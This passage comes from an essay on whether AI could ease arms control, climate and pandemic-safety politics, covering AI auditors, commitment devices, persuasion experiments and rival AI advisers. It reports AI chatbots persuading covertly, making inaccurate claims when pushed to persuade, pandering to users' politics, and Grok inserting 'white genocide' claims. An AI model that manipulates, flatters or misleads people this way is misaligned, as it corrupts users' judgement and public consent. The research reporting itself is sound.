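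In October, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, still saw no basis for resuming talks with Washington on the nuclear balance (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)). A month later Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)) and no timetable. Putin acknowledged that the statement would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). More hopefully, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

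Distrust is only part of the reason New START has no successor. The United States, Russia and China also disagree about which weapons to count and who should cut first. China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and Russia refuses to discuss nuclear weapons separately from the rest of its relationship with the United States.

### Cheaper and more private inspections

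AI could probably help most by letting rivals check on each other without learning each other's secrets. The proposal for AI facilitators and negotiators also included an AI auditor. Two organisations would hire it together and agree on its questions. It would read all of one side's records, ask for anything that seemed missing, send both sides the same report and then delete the records. Such an auditor might have eased the American worry about secrets in the bioweapons talks.

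The researchers consider this auditor harder to build than most of their other tools. Both sides would have to be sure that it was accurate, that nobody had tampered with it and that the hardware leaked nothing.

Physicists have already worked out how an inspector can get a yes-or-no answer without learning anything else. Suppose a country wants to prove that two boxes hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each holds 30, the country secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which box to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 in both. If the boxes held 30 and 20, the country would have to put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other and hope that the inspector's choice brought both totals to 100. It would have a 50% chance of passing one round, but only about a 3% chance of passing five. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston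 proposed using neutrons in a similar way to confirm that a warhead matches a genuine one without revealing its design.

In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described an AI that would distinguish real warheads from fakes. They trained it on simulated weapons and put a perforated screen between the detector and the warhead to hide the design. Someone would still have to bring the warhead to the detector.

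Satellites need less cooperation than inspectors do. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's bases any time soon. One of its analysts and a Princeton researcher have proposed using satellites to count missile launchers and track heavy bombers, with some help from the country being observed. The START I treaty of 1991 set a precedent by letting each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open. AI can search far more images than human analysts can. Satellites can't see inside a missile to count its warheads, but the United States suspected Russia's small breach in 2024 without having inspectors there.

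### Catching a cheat and punishing one

Suppose a country would gain 10 by breaking a treaty and lose 30 to retaliation if the other countries caught it. With a 20% chance of getting caught, its expected loss is 6, so it is better off cheating. If AI raises the chance to 60%, the expected loss is 18 and the country complies. But if it would lose only 5 to retaliation, it is better off cheating even when the others are certain to find out.

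Better monitoring therefore helps most where the other parties can and will respond, and it gives them more time to do so. If satellites reveal that a rival is refilling its silos, the other side has years to match it, so the rival gains little by starting. Monitoring helps less with bombers, because crews can load them in days.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed even though the monitoring worked. UN inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits, but the United States left in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Better inspections wouldn't have saved the deal, because the inspectors were checking Iran's promises and the United States was the first to leave.

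Inspection also needs consent, which a government can withdraw. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. In 2022 Russia refused to let inspections under New START resume after a pause for the pandemic. An AI auditor would need the same consent, but it could make a refusal more revealing. Governments with legitimate secrets now have a good reason to keep inspectors out, and they would lose it if everyone trusted the auditor to protect those secrets.

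### Whether openness would keep governments honest

Krier accepts Acemoglu's point that a ruler can always go back on a deal, but he argues that AI would give the ruler more to lose by doing so. If AI agents recorded prices and payments publicly, a government would find it harder to take the money unnoticed. Automated audits could monitor public spending for signs of corruption or regulatory capture. He suggests automated escrow and reputation systems for private deals.

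His reply is most convincing for promises that governments break quietly. If a ministry diverted money meant for a coal region, an AI that read every payment could alert the region within a day, and local politicians could put pressure on the ministry before the money was gone.

The American exits were public. On the day he returned to office, Trump signed the order to leave the Paris Agreement on a stage in front of cheering supporters. Publicity makes a promise harder to break only if the people watching want the government to keep it. Trump's supporters wanted him to break this one, and the foreigners who lost by it could not vote in American elections.

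A government can also get rid of its auditors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and fraud in federal departments. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight who sued. An AI auditor would work faster, but it would depend on the same government for access to records. Congress could make interference harder by guaranteeing that access by law. But a president could ignore the law, and a later Congress could repeal it.

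### Payment up front, independent agencies and escrow

People have long used devices that make promises safer, though not perfectly secure. The simplest is to pay earlier. If the coal region received 40 of the promised 100 at once and the other 60 in equal parts over nine years, the offer would be worth about 63 at the original odds, and the region should accept. But the government would then have to worry that the region will take the 40 and keep the plant running.

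They could reduce both risks by trading in small steps. If the plant had ten equal units worth 6 each, the region could close one after each payment of 10. It would gain 4 each time and lose nothing if the payments stopped. Russia sold its weapons uranium to the United States similarly, one shipment at a time. But closing the plant would take ten years even if all went well, and at the original odds only four or five units would close on average. An AI could compare thousands of such schedules and find one that left neither side badly exposed. This would help because negotiators may focus on the total and neglect the timing.

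Governments can also hand a decision to an agency that doesn't face elections. A finance minister who controls interest rates is tempted to cut them before a vote, so investors expect inflation whatever the minister promises. In 1997 a new British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, and investors' expectations of long-term inflation fell almost immediately. Parliament could take this power back with an ordinary law, but it hasn't, partly because investors would demand higher interest on government debt. Krier's argument fits this case well, because investors can penalize the government within hours. Coal regions and poor countries waiting for climate money have no comparable way to punish a government.

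Under an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the money until both sides have kept their promises. In January 1981, Iran and the United States trusted each other so little that their negotiators would not meet, so Algerian diplomats carried messages between them. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England controlled by Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money, part of which went to repay Iran's debts. Escrow suited this deal because it was a single exchange that an outsider could easily confirm. But a promise never to build more warheads has no end date on which to return the deposit, and Russia, China and the United States would each have to find a bank that the other two could not pressure.

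## How far AI persuasion could overcome resistance

Persuasion could in principle remove any political obstacle, because it changes what people want instead of working around it. A senator persuaded to want a treaty would vote for it without a side payment, and no escrow account would be needed to hold a government to a promise it wanted to keep. In written conversation, AI is already more persuasive than the best humans researchers have tested against it. How much this would help depends on whether the people standing in the way will listen.

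### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

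The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
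| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any stage of their own conversations, but they improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

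The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI was limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. So the AI probably argues about as well as an excellent debater, but much faster, and has no special method of persuasion.

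In the last experiment, the volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and they increased donations by about 7 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21 pence, more than three times as much.

AI conversations can also persuade people more than the advertisements campaigns use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested both on a proposal to let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. A conversation with an AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

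### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes an AI persuasive by having about 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Giving the AI personal information about its listener added less than one point to its effect. Extra training had the largest effect, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions. The AI was most persuasive when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

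The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate.

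The models' persuasiveness probably didn't come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. A campaign for a well-supported measure might therefore stay honest without becoming much less persuasive.

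The AI would have to check its own claims, because it couldn't rely on its listeners to check them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

### Signatures, donations and time

People can change their minds about a measure without doing anything to support it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. It involved 14,779 British adults and eight petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

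The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. Emphasizing facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it won the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it.

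That could help measures that many people favour but few campaign for. A campaign for DNA screening, for example, might need to get its supporters to act more than it needs to win over opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the largest possible donation in these experiments was a few pounds, so these results don't show whether AI could get people to give up their evenings or change their vote.

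AI's effects on opinion shrink over time, but part of them lasts for months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments against human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

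A temporary change in opinion may be enough to win a referendum, and the new law can then attract its own defenders, as Washington State's carbon market did. DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles attract defenders less easily, since people rarely notice a pandemic that didn't happen. Regular conversations with AI might sustain support for such measures, but researchers have yet to test this.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

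In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to talk about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks.

After four weeks, some people's chatbots began arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These chatbots raised the subject only when it fit the conversation, and they did not reveal their aim. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

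Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny amount compared with how much people's opinions differ. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion changed support by about one percentage point, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

This is partly because 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it is connected with jobs and money. When it still came up too rarely, they added an economic news story and suggested questions to create more openings. They estimated that reaching as many people without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

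Low exposure explains only part of the weak result, because the estimated effect among people who got the message was still just 0.068. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and a passing remark during a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

People in the covert group were also more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. The researchers had kept its instructions mild to avoid suspicion. A company could push harder, but it would risk being as obvious as xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball.

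This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change everyone's politics through small remarks. We can infer less from it about a campaign that is open about its aim. Such a campaign could have the larger effect on everyone it can get to talk to it.

### Why attention is the limit

An AI can write to everyone in a country at once, but each person still has to read what it writes. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. If 5% of adults spent that long with a campaign's AI and it raised their agreement by 12.9 points, average agreement among all adults would rise by about 0.6 points. If the effect faded as it did in the experiments, the rise would shrink to about 0.1 points within a year. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise average agreement no more than doubling its audience would.

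Few people seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude concerned elections or voting. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

A government could pay people to talk with a persuasive AI. The volunteers in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, so 14 minutes of their time cost about £2.80. At that rate, paying 50 million people for one conversation each would cost about £140 million, which a rich country could afford. However, many people would refuse, and most of the effect on the others would fade unless the government kept paying. Some voters would also resent the government for using their taxes to persuade them.

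The best argument that attention will become less scarce is that people already give it to AI for other reasons. Hundreds of millions use chatbots every week. If they come to rely on one assistant for years and ask it which policies to support, nobody will have to pay them to listen. A twelve-week experiment can't show how much influence such an assistant might have. But that influence would belong mainly to the company that trains the assistant, not to whoever has the best plan for preventing a pandemic.

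### Persuading people who already agree

For many of these measures, most of the public doesn't need persuading. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about global warming. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it, and 89% wanted their government to do more.

People can support a policy even when they know it will cost them money. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a worldwide carbon price whose revenue would be shared equally among everyone on Earth. Although people in rich countries would lose money on average, three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it, and further experiments suggested that their support was sincere.

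Nuclear arms control is even more popular. NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 registered American voters, in which 91% wanted a new agreement with Russia to keep or reduce the limits on nuclear weapons. Of those who had voted for President Trump, 85% wanted him to accept Russia's offer to observe New START's limits for another year. The treaty expired four weeks later without an agreement.

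These figures probably exaggerate how much the public would insist on. University of Gothenburg's *Survey across the Global South sheds new light on support* (2025) reports on interviews with 8,400 people in seven countries, including India and Nigeria. Most people rated climate action as important, but they gave it lower priority when they had to choose between it and health, education or reducing poverty. In the American nuclear survey, 41% said a candidate's support for a deal would make no difference to their vote. That survey asked only about Russia, whereas the administration insists that any future agreement must also cover China, according to Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). Some of the 91% might have accepted this objection to a Russia-only deal if they had heard it.

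AI persuasion could therefore still help turn mild approval into a priority. It could also correct a widespread tendency to underestimate other people's willingness to contribute. People in the global climate survey guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would give 1% of their income. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action* (2025) reports that 191 people attending the UN Environment Assembly, including politicians and negotiators, put the worldwide figure at 37%. Both estimates were far too low. People who expected others to contribute were also more willing to contribute themselves, although this may be because willing people assume that others are like them.

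### Persuading officials

If the public is already in favour, the people left to persuade are legislators, donors, company directors and heads of government. Experiments with legislators give some reason for pessimism, because their attention is also scarce. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 American legislators to see accurate figures on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at the figures in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who looked were no better informed afterwards.

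*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments with professional lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. The political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially. Correcting this error did not change the politicians' opinions, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024).

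Other experiments had more success. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's representatives the results for their districts. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes on time. This made their towns about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. Druckman, Kang and colleagues also changed legislators' views by correcting what they believed about the other party's supporters, as reported in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*.

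In both New Mexico and Brazil, the information showed officials how to get something they already wanted. Representatives wanted to be re-elected, and mayors wanted more revenue. No powerful group stood to lose from a reminder letter. An AI could do a great deal of good by finding similar cases, where an official is blocking or neglecting a measure by mistake.

Researchers don't seem to have tested AI persuasion on legislators. In the example of the hundred senators, a stronger treaty was seven votes short. If senators were as easy to persuade as paid volunteers, an AI that converted 48% of opponents would win over about 19 of the 40 who opposed it. But a senator who changes sides, unlike a volunteer who moves a slider on a screen, has to explain the change to voters, donors and party leaders, and will hear their arguments as well as the AI's.

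However good its arguments were, the AI would also need a chance to make them to policymakers. In one experiment, an organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. Senior policymakers were between three and four times as likely to make themselves available when the organisation revealed that the members were donors.

A company's directors may accept every argument for a measure and still oppose it because it would lose the company money. An AI could convince the head of an oil company that climate change is dangerous, but a strict carbon price would still make some of the company's oil fields worthless. If the head supported the carbon price anyway, the shareholders could appoint someone else. Persuading Russia's negotiator on autonomous weapons would also achieve little if his government had told him to refuse.

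Public persuasion has sometimes reached leaders, however. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* cites research showing that public pressure influenced every stage of arms control during the Cold War. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. The next year, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered more than the march or the film, but Reagan's policy had changed more than his interests. When so few people make the decision, persuading one of them can matter more than persuading a large part of the public.

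### Is it right to persuade a whole population?

Governments have long tried to persuade people to stop smoking and wear seat belts, and few people object. Supporters of using AI to persuade the public can add that a pandemic harms everyone, including people who never heard the case for preventing it. If the AI tells the truth and people are free to stop listening, it may inform them better than ordinary political advertising does. On this view, refusing to use an honest method that works could lead to deaths.

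The main objection is that such persuasion would undermine public consent. A safety law is legitimate partly because the public could have rejected it. If a government can reliably produce the agreement it needs, that agreement no longer limits what the government can do. This would be a problem even if every claim were true, because nobody can properly weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes. It would also matter who decided what counted as safety, since a government that believed more nuclear weapons would keep the country safe could use the same method to win support for building them.

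People who would lose from a measure have another reason to object to AI persuasion. Suppose an AI talks a coal miner into accepting the closure of the mine without compensation. This removes the political obstacle, but the miner bears the loss. A side payment would have left the miner better off, but no one needs to offer one if persuasion is cheaper. It may be fair to change someone's mind about the facts, but it is much harder to justify talking them out of defending a real interest.

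Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, argue that covert influence is wrong because it conceals its purpose. They tested whether persuasion still works when people know its purpose by having 1,500 British adults each discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Some participants got no notice, some saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and others saw the label together with the chatbot's aim and instructions.

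| What people saw | Rise in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label saying it was AI | 13.1 |
| The label, the chatbot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no real difference to how persuasive it was, probably because nearly everyone could already tell. EU law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose cut the effect in half. But the disclosure showed people the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal, so some of them may have been reacting to the deceit rather than the attempt to persuade. A campaign that was open about its goal might therefore keep more than half of its effect.

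A government that accepted the consent objection could publish its AI's instructions, let outsiders check the AI's claims, and use it only with people who had asked to hear from it. The government could also give opponents the same tools, though their arguments might then cancel out the government's. These safeguards would all make the persuasion easier to defend, but most would make it less effective.

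### Backlash

People may turn against a cause because of how its supporters promote it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how 3,600 people in the United States and Britain reacted to descriptions of different kinds of campaign contact. They found openly persuasive contact less acceptable than purely informational contact and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They also reacted more negatively, in similar ways, to contact through an AI than to contact through a human. In the disclosure experiment, people who learned the chatbot's purpose wanted stronger penalties for the campaign that had used it.

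Those were reactions to imaginary or experimental campaigns, but people reacted the same way to a real one. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Even people who had asked for counterarguments were furious when they found out. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

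The damage can be far worse when public health depends on trust. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. After newspapers revealed the ruse, the Taliban used it to discredit vaccines. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann estimated that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in the districts where Islamist parties were strongest, relative to districts where those parties were weakest. The vaccines were as safe as before, but parents had learned that the people offering them might have another purpose. A health agency caught using AI to manipulate the public could face the same suspicion in the next pandemic, when it would need people to believe its warnings within days.

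## Rival factions with equally capable AI advisers

A health agency that uses AI to win support for a vaccine stockpile will have opponents, and they can use AI too. In experiments, an AI out-argued elite debaters in writing, but each volunteer saw only one side's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that important political choices are usually contests between rivals trying to persuade the same people. If every faction's adviser improves at the same rate, the faction that won before may still win.

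### A raffle with unequal stakes

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a raffle. Each side buys as many tickets as it likes, its chance of winning equals its share of the tickets, and nobody gets their money back. Lobbying is similar because both sides pay for research, advertisements and meetings whether or not they win.

Suppose the supporters of a safety law have $20 million at stake and the opponents have $100 million. Each side keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. With five times as much at stake, the opponents spend five times as much, about $13.9 million to the supporters' $2.8 million. The supporters therefore have a 20/120, or about 17%, chance of winning. The law may still do more good than harm overall, because Olson's scattered beneficiaries have a lot at stake in total but spend little on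 the contest.

Now suppose AI makes every dollar ten times as effective. Both sides end up with ten times as many tickets, so the supporters' chance is still 17%. But if only the supporters have an AI, and it makes their money five times as effective, their chance rises to 50%.

| Who gets better AI | Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Supporters' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2.8 million | $13.9 million | 17% |
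| Both sides, ten times as effective | $2.8 million | $13.9 million | 17% |
| Supporters only, five times as effective | $5 million | $25 million | 50% |
| Opponents only, five times as effective | $0.7 million | $3.7 million | 4% |

The quality of the AI matters less here than who has it and when. Even a brilliant model doesn't change the odds if everyone can buy it. But if the supporters get a modest model a year early and the vote falls in that year, they could pass the law, and the veto rules that protected the old policy would then protect the new one. A closer contest is also more expensive, with the two sides' combined spending rising from about $17 million to $30 million when the odds are even.

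But AI may not help both sides equally. An oil company already employs good analysts and lobbyists, while a residents' group may be getting its first analyst. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a political science paper, predicts that AI will make the most difference to groups with few resources, by making it easier for them to follow politics and produce material. If AI made the supporters ten times as effective and the opponents only twice as effective, the supporters would have the fivefold advantage they need for an even chance.

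AI could also bring in groups that now stay out of the contest. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the contest for any number of sides and shows that a group won't take part if its costs are too high relative to its stake. In the example, a third group with $10 million at stake in its own version of the law would buy no tickets. It would still buy none if everyone's costs fell by the same proportion, but it would join if its own costs fell by more than 40% and the others' stayed the same. Some of these newcomers will oppose safety measures, as the French drivers did.

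### Letters against clean-heating rules

Opponents of environmental rules already hire firms that sell AI tools, although it is hard to tell what the AI contributes. In June 2025 the air regulator for greater Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against charging fees on new gas heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* report, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for such campaigns.

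The headline overstated the evidence, since the report itself said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using any. The regulator contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Two confirmed that they had written, three knew nothing about their letters and the rest didn't reply. Five replies are too few to judge the other 20,000 comments. The comments also may not have decided the vote, because almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

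A similar dispute followed around San Francisco, where regulators were considering when to enforce a rule to phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 letters against the rule came from a software company that uses AI, not from concerned residents. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company, and Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter. The council did not answer questions about what Chevron's money was for. The regulator's staff recommended a year's delay. Again, nobody has shown that an AI wrote the letters.

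These cases are therefore better evidence of what well-funded opponents are willing to try than of what AI can do for them. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. If officials start to distrust all letters, genuine ones will lose influence too. Rival groups would then rely more on private meetings and donations, where AI does less for a group without money.

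### Whether competing advisers reveal the truth

The raffle leaves out an advantage that the truth may have in an argument, where a rival can expose a lie. Economists have worked out some conditions under which a decision-maker can learn the truth from advisers with their own interests.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much one biased adviser can communicate when nobody can check the advice. Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on a vaccine stockpile. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. Only the adviser knows it, and the adviser always wants the minister to spend $10 million more than that. The minister can't trust an exact figure, because the adviser would inflate it.

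At best, the adviser can credibly report whether the right amount is below or above $30 million. The minister then spends $15 million or $65 million, the middle of each range. If the right amount is exactly $30 million, the adviser wants $40 million, which is equally far from both budgets. The adviser prefers the smaller budget when the right amount is below $30 million and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. An adviser who wanted $25 million more than the right amount could communicate nothing useful. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the adviser in this model already knows the right amount.

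Rival advisers can inform a minister better when the minister can check their evidence. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied advisers who can hide facts but can't forge them. The finance ministry has a reason to produce evidence when the minister is about to spend too much, and the vaccine maker has a reason to do so when the minister is about to spend too little. Even a gullible minister will decide correctly, provided that every possible mistake hurts some adviser who has the evidence to correct it. AI could help by making more claims easy to check. But two parties that take money from the same donor may both prefer to hide a fact about that donor.

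Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica concluded in 2017 that competition between advisers can be relied on to bring out at least as much information as collaboration only if each adviser can supply, alone, whatever information the others leave out. Equally intelligent advisers may not meet this condition, because they may have different data. For example, a campaign group's AI can't analyse an oil company's emissions records if it has never seen them. A law that made the company disclose them could help the campaigners more than a better model would.

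The minister also needs time to consider the evidence. An AI could bury an inconvenient fact among dozens of others without hiding it.

### Advisers that please their users

Rival factions could end up believing different facts even if nobody set out to mislead them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than its user and cares both about accuracy and about whether the user feels better off, so it has a reason to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the tilt, but they still learn less, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts. Users who don't understand it take the flattery as information, so the beliefs of two factions that consult the same AI can move further apart.

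In this model, well-informed users get more accurate advice. The distortion matters most when people's political preferences conflict with their beliefs. For example, if someone dislikes taxes but thinks climate change is dangerous, a sycophantic AI might play down the danger.

*AI Pandering (2026)* tested ChatGPT and Grok for this behaviour, using AI programs that posed as users and revealed their politics only indirectly, in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Invented users may be more predictable than real people, so the percentages may be lower in ordinary use. More reassuringly, an experiment cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think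 tank, found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as those who used Google.

Some users will want a biased adviser. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes American guidance that tells developers not to build partisan judgements into a model unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. The newsletter argues that people should choose a slant openly instead of letting the AI guess what they want. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* covers seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and warns that the market could split along ideological lines.

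Several AIs can agree on a wrong conclusion because they share a mistake. In the week before Japan's election in February 2026, researchers described imaginary voters to five models from three companies and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, according to Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific. The researchers attributed this to which sources the models could find and read. Factions that compared the models' answers would not have noticed the problem.

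### Hearing an AI on each side

People may judge claims better if they hear two AIs debate them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, questioned either two AIs on opposite sides or a single AI that argued for the truth only about half the time, and then judged the claims again.

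Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two AIs but slipped from 61% to 60% with one. When the single AI argued for a falsehood to people who had been right, half of them changed to the wrong answer. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62% to 69% after they heard both sides, but it also rose after they heard only one, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific subjects and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two AIs raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

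These experiments are the best evidence that rival AI advisers can bring out facts instead of cancelling each other out. The gains are modest, since guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. The participants also had nothing to lose by accepting the truth, unlike a company whose oil fields would become worthless.

Somebody would have to arrange for people to hear both sides. Velez and colleagues concluded that even one-sided persuasive conversations are rare in everyday chatbot use. Judges, negotiators and legislative committees may therefore be a better audience than voters, because hearing both sides is already part of their job.

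### Attacking the adviser

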